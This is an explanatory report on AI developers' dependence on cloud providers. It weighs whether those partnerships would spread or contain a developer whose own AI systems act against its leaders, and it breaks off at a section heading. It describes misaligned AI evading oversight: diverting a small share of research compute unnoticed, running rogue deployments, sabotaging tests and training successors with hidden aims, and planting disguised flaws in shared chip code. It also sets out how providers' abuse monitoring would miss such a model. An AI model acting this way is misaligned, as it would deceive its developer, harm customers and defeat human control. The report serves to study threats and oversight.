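# Cloud providers and a compromised AI developer: partnerships as a route outward and as a check

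## How AI developers depend on cloud companies

Cloud providers rent out computers over a network. They build or lease data centers, fill them with machines and charge customers, called tenants, to use them. The three largest providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are among the companies known as hyperscalers. Neoclouds are smaller, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers are among the biggest customers of both hyperscalers and neoclouds, because training a frontier model and serving it to millions of people takes more specialized chips than most developers own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both do their computing largely on other companies' machines.

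Most writing about these arrangements concerns their cost, but they would also matter for safety if a developer's own AI systems turned against it. A compromised developer is an AI company whose own AI systems act against its leaders' intentions and effectively control some of its computing or decisions. In a mild case, AI might secretly run its own projects on a few research machines. In an extreme case, it might in practice decide what the company does while the executives believe they are in charge. The term does not cover a company that outside hackers have broken into, or one whose leaders misuse an obedient AI.

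The argument for taking the possibility seriously rests mostly on the number of copies a company could run. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considered what AI systems about as capable as people, rather than vastly superhuman ones, could do if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training already has the machines to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated that the computing needed to create the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This estimate depends on a forecast of how much computing the training would take, and could be far off. A much smaller number would be enough inside one company. If copies of a model wrote the code, ran the experiments and checked one another's work, they would outnumber the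 employees who were supposed to supervise them. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the copies would work together against the staff, because even a great many copies would pose little threat if they reported one another.

AI systems that controlled one developer would still need far more for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. A developer employs some thousands of people, has no army, and depends on other firms for chips and electricity. Whether AI could get what it needed from inside a compromised developer would depend on that developer's ties to the outside, and its cloud partnerships are among the strongest of these. The partnerships might give the AI access to more computing power and to the systems of the providers' customers. They might also give an outsider the means to inspect the developer's machines, cut them off or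 take them over. Judging between these possibilities first requires knowing who owns and operates what.

### The layers of a rented data center

The bottom layer is the building, with its grid connection, transformers, backup generators, cooling plant, locked doors and fiber-optic lines to the outside. The cloud provider may own all of this or lease the space from a landlord. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's tally of computing contracts, companies often resell leased data center space as cloud computing, so adding up leases and cloud contracts can count the same money twice. Whoever operates the building can cut the electricity to a hall without touching any software.

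The chips sit in servers inside the halls, connected by a fast internal network. The cloud provider usually owns the chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes the hyperscalers as owning both the data centers and the chips that run Anthropic's models. But the semiconductor company Broadcom leases chips directly to an Anthropic subsidiary, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in contracts that Anthropic filed before its share sale. Under such a lease, one company can own the chips, another can operate the building, and a third can use the machines.

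The control plane, the layer above the hardware, is the software a provider uses to create, connect, monitor and shut down tenants' machines. A tenant can send it requests, for example to start a thousand machines or attach some storage, and it carries them out if the tenant's account has permission. The provider's own engineers have much wider powers and can stop a machine, close an account or block a network route without the tenant's agreement. Most servers also contain a small management processor, separate from the main one, that lets the provider restart or switch off the server even when the tenant's operating system no longer responds.

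The developer controls the top layer, which is the software it runs as the cloud company's tenant. This layer includes the operating system, the scheduler that assigns work to the chips, the training code, the records of experiments and the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Anthropic has added a program that works across its suppliers' clouds. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) describes this "proprietary orchestration layer" as a kind of router that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD.

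AI inside a compromised developer would start in this top layer. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models to write code and run experiments within the company, can give those models accounts and permissions there from the beginning. With enough accounts and permissions, AI could send commands to every cluster the developer rents, and it could use a program like Anthropic's router to move work between providers without signing a contract or breaking into anything. To take over the control plane, the chips or the power supply, it would also have to break into the provider, or deceive or recruit people who work there.

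Each layer of computing depends on the one below it. Software needs working chips, and chips need power, so a developer cannot use its own software to keep a server running once the cloud provider has switched it off. However, control of the hardware does not automatically let the provider read the developer's work. The developer can encrypt its data and in some cases can shield it from the provider even while the chips are using it.

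How precisely a provider can act on a tenant depends on what the tenant has rented. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. The provider can use it to pause or delete one virtual machine while the others keep running. Developers use virtual machines for websites, databases and smaller jobs, and hyperscalers also rent out many of their AI chips as part of virtual machines.

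For the largest training runs, a developer usually rents a whole cluster, meaning thousands of servers on one network that it alone uses for months or years. These machines are often "bare metal", with no hypervisor, and the developer installs its own operating system and scheduler. The provider still controls the building, the network links, the management processors and the repair crews, but it can see less of the work and intervene less precisely. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a deal under which the neocloud Nscale would supply Anthropic with 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips at one campus in West Virginia from the end of 2027. Halting a tenant at that scale would be more like shutting a factory than closing an account. Whole clusters do make intervention easier in one way, because the provider knows exactly which halls the developer occupies and can close them without stopping other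 customers' work. Virtual machines allow finer control, but a developer's virtual machines may be mixed in with those of thousands of other tenants.

### Four kinds of tie

Cloud providers rent computing to AI developers, resell their models, hold their shares and work with them on chip design. Each of these activities gives providers a different kind of access or influence, but they are easy to confuse because the same few companies do all four.

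Of the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, rented computing involves the most money and is the only one that gives a provider physical control of the machines a developer uses. A developer could hardly exist without it. In its prospectus, which Forlini quotes, Anthropic told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it in AI, might put their own needs first when chips are scarce, and could "gain insight" into how its business runs. Anthropic raised these points as commercial risks, but the last also means that a provider learns something about a developer just by supplying it with computing.

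Cloud providers resell developers' models through managed model services, which let customers use a model inside their own cloud accounts. For example, a company that already keeps its data with Amazon can call Claude through Amazon Bedrock without moving that data elsewhere, and Amazon supplies the machines and bills the company. The model then works close to the data and software of businesses whose main relationship is with Amazon. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their own products. A developer's AI may therefore already be in use inside the company that owns the machines it runs on.

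Cloud providers' shares in Anthropic give them very little control over it. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more on request, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion in April and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon carries its stake on its books at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. But the stock has no votes, and the agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each investor can waive its own cap.

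Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board, while the founders' special share has 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote. Strategic business partners are the main holders of a nonvoting class. If Amazon or Google wanted to act against a compromised Anthropic, it would have to use its machines, contracts or money, because it could not outvote the other shareholders. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest cloud shareholder, with a stake of about 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

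Jointly designed chips are the least visible of the four ties. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that its engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future generations of Trainium, writing low-level code for the chips and contributing to the software that runs them. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of AI chips designed by OpenAI. In projects like these, a developer's staff, and increasingly the AI tools they use, work below the top layer of the data center, on the hardware and its basic software, so the layers are less separate in practice than they appear in a diagram.

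### Who supplies whom

Much more is known publicly about Anthropic's suppliers than about OpenAI's, because US law required Anthropic to disclose its large obligations before its initial public offering. It did so in a filing on October 26, 2026, and then in amended versions. The offering closed on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

According to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the November 2 amendment to the filing commits Anthropic to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short, it must pay the difference. The providers must deliver before they are paid, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft order that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean calculates that the three minimums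 total roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has become a supplier on the same scale. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Further agreements up to October raised the maximum total to $120.5 billion. Zinner puts the monthly bill at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the combined yearly average of the three hyperscalers' minimums. This comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's relative importance, because Anthropic may spend well above the minimums and either side can end the SpaceX agreements at short notice from early 2027. Still, SpaceX is one of the companies that could switch off Anthropic's machines,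 although it is not a traditional cloud provider.

Anthropic also has deals with smaller suppliers. Kobie puts the Nscale deal at $45 billion over six years, and Lambda, another neocloud, has a commitment of similar size. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a six-year agreement with the startup, Volta. Akamai, an older company best known for speeding up the delivery of websites, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. Cape Fear Advisors found that contract in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus. More companies therefore host Anthropic's computing than Anthropic has publicly listed.

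Some of this capacity does not exist yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing and that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. The number of suppliers in 2028 could be quite different from the number now. Anthropic has also begun to lease its own chips and dedicated data centers through a program called Anthropic Direct, though other firms will manage the sites.

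Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Kahn's figure of at least $475 billion covers cloud purchases from the main partners. Of that, $389.9 billion is for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, counting the SpaceX deals at their maximum value, and the rest is for Nscale and Lambda. Adding chip leases brings Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. The best single figure for late 2026 is $900.9 billion, from the amendment of November 10, which replaced an earlier $895.4 billion. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) explains, it covers purchase and lease obligations of all kinds through 2045, most of them for computing and its supporting infrastructure. About half of it, $451.2 billion according to AIStockWire, is future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not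 started by the end of September. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after that date. Of the earlier total, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, Anthropic classed about $213.8 billion as either terminable or dependent on conditions such as a supplier's financing. The $900.9 billion is therefore a fair measure of how much computing Anthropic has arranged to get, but a poor measure of what any one provider controls today.

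There is no equivalent document for OpenAI. The newsletter AIStockWire added up OpenAI's commitments from suppliers' filings and company announcements, and its total is $730.4 billion at face value. Oracle has the largest share, about $300 billion, all of it for Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Microsoft has $250 billion, which OpenAI committed to spend on Azure as part of the 2025 restructuring. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, or about $138 billion from OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum. CoreWeave, a neocloud, and Cerebras, which makes its own unusually large AI chips, account for the other $42.4 billion. These figures add up to the newsletter's total, but the tally is secondhand and the terms behind it are mostly unknown.

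| Developer | Supplier | Sum committed | What the sum is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | minimum, April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | minimum, May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | minimum, November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | ceiling, to 2029 | Zinner |
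| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda | about $85 billion together | partly dependent on financing and leases | Kahn |
| Anthropic | Akamai | about $11.6 billion | seven years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic | Volta | $10 billion | six years | Stanciuc |
| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | face value, Stargate | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | face value, Azure | AIStockWire |
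| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | face value, by subtraction | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | face value | AIStockWire |

As the table shows, Amazon and Microsoft rent machines to both of the largest independent developers, so trouble at either developer would reach suppliers that its main rival also depends on. But neither developer relies on a single provider. Anthropic has at least eight, none of which could halt all of its computing alone.

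The public record has far more detail about money than about operations. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing includes a chip lease and five financing agreements, but no hosting contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. An outsider can learn from the published documents what Anthropic will owe Google in 2033, but not which of Google's engineers may shut down Anthropic's machines or on whose order.

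## The case that cloud partnerships extend a compromised developer's reach

AI that controlled part of a developer would have the use of the company's name. It could order machines, sign in to rented clusters and send out new software just as the company does every day, and the people who received these requests would have little reason to refuse. The case that cloud partnerships would carry the AI outward starts from this point. In full, it runs:

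1. AI inside a compromised developer acts through the company's ordinary authority, which includes its accounts, permissions, budgets and signatures.
2. Cloud providers and their customers treat orders, contracts and software updates that come with this authority as legitimate.
3. They cannot easily tell a request that the AI makes for its own ends from one that the company's leaders want.
4. Under the partnerships, such requests bring the developer things it does not own: more computing, a place for its models in customers' systems, and a part in designing the providers' chips and software.
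5. The AI can therefore gain capacity and access outside the developer without breaking in anywhere.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The closest published work is about what misaligned AI could do inside the company that built it, and extending that work to the company's cloud partners is an inference.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) comes close to the premise about ordinary authority. It warns that companies handing parts of their AI research to AI agents may give a misaligned agent "employee-like affordances and permissions". From this privileged "insider" position, the agent could train its successors to share its aims, or sabotage the tests that would expose them. The paper also quotes an earlier judgment that agents inside AI companies plausibly already have the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning copies that run outside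 the company's control.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) takes the idea of an insider from government security, where it means someone who does harm by misusing access the organization gave them. One of its human examples is an insider who denied a city administrative control over parts of its own network. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop such a person, who already has authorized access. The outward-route argument extends this reasoning to partnerships, holding that if AI is an insider at the developer, and the cloud provider trusts the developer as a partner, the AI inherits some of that trust.

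Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways to harm, including sabotage of research at other well-funded AI developers and sabotage of decisions within major governments. In both cases, the affected organization would most likely be using the model as a tool it had bought, perhaps through a cloud provider.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a power-hungry chief executive uses obedient AI. The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead, because close rivals would make it harder for any single group to act against government and civil society. The same condition applies when the AI is in charge, since a compromised developer would gain much less from access to thousands of businesses if those businesses also used equally capable AI from its competitors.

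Some evidence suggests that providers act on a developer's request. In June 2026 Amazon began to offer two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, through Amazon Bedrock. Three days later, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services (AWS) to revoke access for all users, citing a US government export control directive, and the models went offline. But a request to withdraw a product, backed by a government directive, is about the easiest kind to grant. AWS might scrutinize a request much more closely if it gave Anthropic new access or cost Amazon money.

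Providers also deal with people at the developer and might call them about an odd request. How much the call would help depends on how far the compromise had gone. If the AI had only borrowed an engineer's account, the engineer's manager could quickly expose it, but if executives were relying on the AI's advice while believing themselves in charge, they might sincerely confirm the request.

### More computing power

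In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built for its own models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that the site has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, which Anthropic was due to receive within the month. The lease is a convenient example because one customer took the whole site and the number of chips is public.

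The number of AI copies such a site could run depends on how many chips the model needs and how many tasks those chips can handle at once. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the operator spreads its weights over several chips that work together as one model server. Each server can work on many tasks at once because the slow part is reading the weights from memory, and one reading can move every task forward by a step. If a model server needs 8 chips and handles 50 tasks, the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would make 27,500 servers, which could run about 1.4 million tasks in parallel.

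The 8 and the 50 are both assumptions for illustration. Most of the chips at Colossus 1 are H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 8 of them hold 640 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need 1,000 gigabytes and would not fit. Each task also takes up memory for the text it is working on, so a server that can hold 50 short conversations may have room for only a few long programming jobs. Smaller models and shorter tasks would raise the total.

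| Chips per model server | Tasks per model server | Share of the site | Tasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | all | 5.5 million |
| 8 | 50 | all | about 1.4 million |
| 32 | 50 | all | about 344,000 |
| 8 | 10 | all | 275,000 |
| 32 | 10 | all | about 69,000 |
| 8 | 50 | 1 percent | about 14,000 |

The whole-site totals differ by a factor of 80, so the figure of 1.4 million is only a guide to scale. A task is also a smaller unit than an employee. It might be a single question from a customer or an agent working on a program for days.

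Extra copies would help most with work that divides into separate pieces. They could search a great deal of code for security flaws, carry on many conversations at once, or try thousands of small changes to a training method. They would help much less when each step depends on the one before. For example, having more copies would not make a six-week training run finish sooner. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a problem that one can't solve may defeat the others too. Extra copies also don't gain new permissions, so if one has no authority to sign a contract, neither do the rest.

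Colossus 1 would also be a poor place to train a more capable successor. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which found roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s at the site. In training, all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. xAI reportedly used only 11 percent of its chips' potential, against 40 percent or more at Meta and Google, although Axios notes that weak demand may explain part of the gap. Copies of a finished model don't have to wait for one another, so the site suits a company that wants to run many of them.

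AI could not quietly take over all of a developer's computing. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 mainly to raise the usage limits that had frustrated its customers, and those customers would notice an outage within minutes. Research computing is easier to redirect, because no one outside the developer is waiting for the output and the workload changes from day to day. It is also the larger share. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and, by the company's estimate, less than a third on serving customers.

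A rough calculation shows how much computing a small diversion could provide. If research took just over half of the bill, one percent of the research share would be about $45 million. Mirae estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $3 per chip per hour. At that price, $45 million would pay for about 3,400 chips for six months. With 8 chips per model server and 50 tasks on each server, they could run about 21,000 tasks in parallel. A one percent diversion might well escape notice in a research organization where people constantly start, abandon and repeat experiments, though automatic checks on who is using which chips would make it harder to hide.

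A diversion like this requires no help from the cloud provider, and AI could do the same on machines the developer owned. Partnerships let the developer add computing capacity faster. A large data center takes years to build, but a developer can rent one in weeks, as Anthropic did in Memphis. Urgent requests for capacity are also normal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but in early 2026 was growing at a rate of 80 times a year, according to Axios. Anthropic has since signed a $10 billion agreement with a supplier that was a week old. A provider that had watched Anthropic grow this quickly would be unlikely to find another large order suspicious.

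The main objection is that renting capacity doesn't make the AI any more independent. Someone else controls the buildings that house the extra chips, and every new supplier is another company that could notice something wrong or shut the machines down. Large contracts also leave written records and pass through lawyers, finance staff and sometimes a board.

Defenders of the argument can reply that each new supplier also receives a copy of the model weights, or at least of the software that fetches them. With eight or more suppliers, no single one could stop everything, and how freely SpaceX could take back even one site, Colossus 1, is disputed. An AI might also need the extra capacity for only a few weeks, to finish a piece of work before anyone acted. Partnerships do let a compromised developer grow faster than it could alone, but other companies can still withdraw the capacity it gains.

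### Customers' systems

More computing would let the AI do more work but would not by itself bring it into contact with anyone else's data or software. Managed model services might do that. Thousands of companies use Claude or OpenAI's models through their cloud accounts, and they often let the models read internal documents, write code and operate other programs. Whether the developer could use this access against those companies depends on who operates the service, and one cloud company can sell the same model under two different arrangements.

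#### Services that the cloud provider runs

AWS's *Data protection* describes how AWS runs developers' models on Amazon Bedrock. In each region, AWS keeps a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer whose models it sells. After the developer delivers its model, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's inference software (which runs the finished model to answer requests) and training software in that account. A customer's request goes to this copy, and the answer comes back without passing through the developer's machines. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer has no access to them, the logs or what customers write.

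AWS does not give the developer access to the systems that run its model on Bedrock. An AI that controlled every Anthropic account could not use those accounts to read a Bedrock customer's prompts or replace the model mid-conversation. To change the model, it would have to send AWS a new version and wait for AWS to install it.

Google sells Claude on similar terms. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes a service in which Google operates the models, governs the handling of data and sets the models' retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's own. The service lacks several features that would let the model do more by itself, including code execution and Anthropic's system for running long-lived agents. Microsoft similarly hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI has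 no access to customers' prompts.

The rules on who may read prompts have changed quickly, however. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use them only if they let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. For all earlier models, prompts and answers had stayed with AWS. Anthropic wanted the data for safety, to catch new kinds of attack on its most capable models. InfoQ reports that the data-sharing setting went live in the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to customers' security teams, and that security software monitoring ordinary Bedrock activity would not have detected a change to the setting.

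AWS has since ended this sharing. AWS's *Data retention* calls the sharing mode "legacy" and says that AWS now reviews the material itself and passes none of it to the developer. In August 2026, Google Cloud was still telling its customers that they had to share prompts from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic. The episode only partly supports the argument that partnerships extend a developer's reach. A developer's policy was enough to get customer data sent outside a provider's boundary, for what looked like a good reason, and many customers would have accepted it. But customers objected loudly, and within months AWS was doing the review itself.

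#### Services that the developer runs

AWS and Google also both sell access to Claude on terms that leave Anthropic in charge. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS operates the software and handles customers' data on Bedrock, while on the Claude Platform Anthropic does both, and AWS checks customers' identities and bills them. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that Google's equivalent runs on Google's machines. Google Cloud advertises it as a way to reach Anthropic's own platform with a Google login.

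Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service for building AI applications, offers one version of Claude "hosted on Azure" and another "hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates. The Azure version covers some models in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families, so the most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic runs the inference and is the data processor, which handles customers' data on their behalf. A business that buys both OpenAI's models and Claude through Foundry may not realize that Microsoft acts as an intermediary with OpenAI but not with Anthropic.

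| Service | Who runs the model | Can the developer's systems read prompts? | Who puts a new version into use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | no | AWS, after the developer delivers it |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | for some models, as of August 2026 | Google |
| OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | no | Microsoft |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | yes | Anthropic |
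| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | yes | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | yes | Anthropic |

The last column is partly an inference from who operates each service. The "yes" entries hold even for customers who have arranged for Anthropic not to keep records, because the service still has to process a prompt to answer it.

Where the developer runs the service, AI with the right accounts at the developer could do much more than the model alone. It could read what customers send, give a chosen customer a different version of the model, or add hidden instructions to that customer's requests. The Claude Platform on AWS also offers agents that run on a schedule, keep memories between sessions and use "credential vaults", which store the passwords and keys they need for other systems. According to Anthropic, an agent session there can run for up to six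 hours without user input before someone has to authenticate it again. Anthropic's own version of the service has no such limit. Customers buy agents to work unattended, so these features are not flaws in an honest company's product. But they are the clearest case in which a compromised developer would reach into other organizations with permissions that those organizations had granted.

#### What the model could carry by itself

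On Bedrock and the other services that a cloud provider runs, a compromised developer can influence customers through little more than the model's behavior. But if AI at the developer had trained a new model to pursue hidden aims and sabotaged the tests meant to catch them, the cloud provider would install that model like any other. Copies inside Amazon's boundary could then put weaknesses into a customer's code or give bad advice on a decision, without further instructions from outside. Honest staff at the developer would miss some of this because the boundary prevents them from seeing what their model does there.

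However, a model in a customer's account can use only the tools and data that the customer allows. It cannot easily coordinate with copies elsewhere, and it leaves records that the customer can check. A compromised developer would also have to ship a new version, because taking control of the company does not change the older models already running on Bedrock. Customers who stayed with an older version would be safe from the new one's hidden aims until the provider withdrew the older version.

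These safeguards are real, but the monitoring is aimed at customers who misuse a model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that breaks the terms of service, followed if necessary by questions to the customer and suspension of access. Google Cloud does much the same. A model quietly working against its customer would produce different signs, and a classifier trained to spot requests for malware might miss a subtle error in a payroll program. Customers also tend to move to new models soon after release, because they are better.

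The evidence supports the original premise only in part, because cloud resale gives a developer's models wide access to other organizations but gives the developer itself access only on some services. The difference would matter a great deal in a crisis. AI that could watch and redirect its copies could react to events, but copies behind a provider's boundary would have only the aims and plans they had acquired in training.

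### Joint engineering on chips and software

A developer's engineers also write some of the low-level code that models run on, as Anthropic's engineers do for Amazon's Trainium chips. If AI writes much of the developer's code, it will write some of this code too.

How far such code could extend the AI's reach depends on where it ends up. Code that runs only on chips the developer rents gives the AI nothing new, since it already controls the software on those machines. Code that the provider merges into the standard software for a chip would run for every tenant who uses that chip. In principle, a hidden flaw there could let someone read another tenant's data or make the chip report less activity than it performs. A flaw in the design of the chip itself would be the hardest to remove, because the chip would have to be replaced, but also the slowest to exploit, because a new chip takes years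 to go from design to data center.

There is much less public evidence for this channel than for the others. The best-documented example of a developer's code inside a provider's systems comes from Bedrock, where AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into its own accounts along with the model. The developer cannot enter those accounts, but its software runs inside them. A hidden function in that software would be copied in too unless AWS found it. How far it could reach would depend on how well AWS isolates the deployment accounts from the rest of its network. AWS has strong commercial reasons to isolate them well because it sells competing developers' models on the same service.

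A human case shows how a trusted contributor can abuse this kind of position. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. He had noticed that some logins took half a second longer than they should, and he found the backdoor before the bad version had reached most Linux machines. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work on the project for about two years and becoming one of its maintainers. Jia Tan did this without breaking into anything. The project had very few maintainers, and nobody was paid to check their work.

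The main objection to this channel is that Amazon and Google are far better able than a volunteer project to catch tampering. Their engineers review outside code, test it and release it to a few machines before the rest. In joint work, staff from both companies read the same code, and chip teams check designs at length because mistakes are so expensive to fix. An AI that tried to hide something in shared code would risk exposing itself to the company best placed to act against it.

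The reply is that review works best against mistakes and obvious attacks. A flaw that looks like an ordinary bug can get past many reviewers, and if someone finds it, its author can deny planting it on purpose. Review would be weaker still if the provider's engineers used the same developer's AI to review the code. Even so, the AI would need luck, because it would have to plant the flaw months or years before it was useful, keep it through later revisions, and then find a way to trigger it on machines it could not otherwise reach. An AI that already had access to a developer's research computers and thousands of customers would have quicker options.

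## The case that cloud partners can stop a compromised developer

A developer that rents its computers leaves them in another company's hands. If AI gained control of Anthropic's accounts, Amazon would still run many of the buildings where that AI was working, and Amazon's engineers would still answer to Amazon. The argument that this gives an outsider a way to stop the AI runs as follows:

1. AI needs large data centers to run in very large numbers or to train more capable successors.
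2. Other companies own or operate the data centers that the developer uses.
3. Those companies control the layers beneath the developer's software, including the power, the network and the control plane.
4. AI that controls the developer does not thereby control any of these companies.
5. A cloud provider can therefore notice signs of trouble and halt the machines without the developer's agreement.
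6. If all the providers did this, the AI would have only the computing it could find elsewhere.

This argument is also a reconstruction, but it has more published work behind it than the case for partnerships as a route outward. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control computing more easily than data or algorithms. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical goods, so their owner can withhold them. The number and speed of chips are easy to measure. Only a few companies make the chips or run the largest data centers. Most of this applies even more directly to a cloud provider, which already knows where the chips are and controls access to the building.

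The same article points out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. A provider therefore has the most control over AI that needs a whole data center and the least over a handful of copies, which might need only a few dozen chips and could keep running on machines nobody would notice. Cutting off a compromised developer would greatly reduce the number of copies but might not eliminate them all.

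Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 expert interviews to ask how outsiders might detect AI that had escaped human control. Models increasingly gain ability by reasoning at length while they work, and the most capable models do this on the machines of a few cloud providers. Bollinger and colleagues call these providers the most reliable place to detect escaped AI. Their method looks for unexpected traffic from an escaped agent to a provider's model services, but a compromised developer would run the model on clusters it already rented, where heavy use is normal. They also found that the companies able to see signs of an escaped agent are not the ones now looking for them.

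The argument does not apply to Google, which trains and runs its Gemini models in its own data centers, so no other company could shut off its machines if it were compromised. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use machines owned by other companies, but each would lose only part of its computing if a single provider cut it off.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest published account of what a provider could do about a customer's AI. It proposes that providers help governments regulate frontier developers, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering, and describes four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

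As a securer, a cloud provider protects the developer's models and data from theft and sabotage. This takes guards and locks, up-to-date low-level software on the servers, firewalls, and barriers that keep tenants out of one another's machines. The customer must also manage its own accounts and permissions. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but not expert groups backed by a government.

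A provider acting as a record keeper stores basic information about who used which machines and for how long. Providers already collect most of this for billing, so the role requires little more than keeping the records safe and deciding who may see them. The records help most after an incident, when investigators need to work out what happened and who was responsible.

Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to check what a customer tells it. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from the running of finished models, and could estimate how much computing each used, without reading the customer's code. Providers could not confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, unless they saw the code and data or had new tools for checking them privately.

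A cloud provider acting as an enforcer limits or ends a customer's access by refusing a large order, reducing the number of machines, stopping one job or closing the whole account. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as "highly feasible". Stopping one dangerous model while leaving the developer's other work running is much harder, because the provider would currently need to see the customer's code or data.

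### What changes when the customer has lost control

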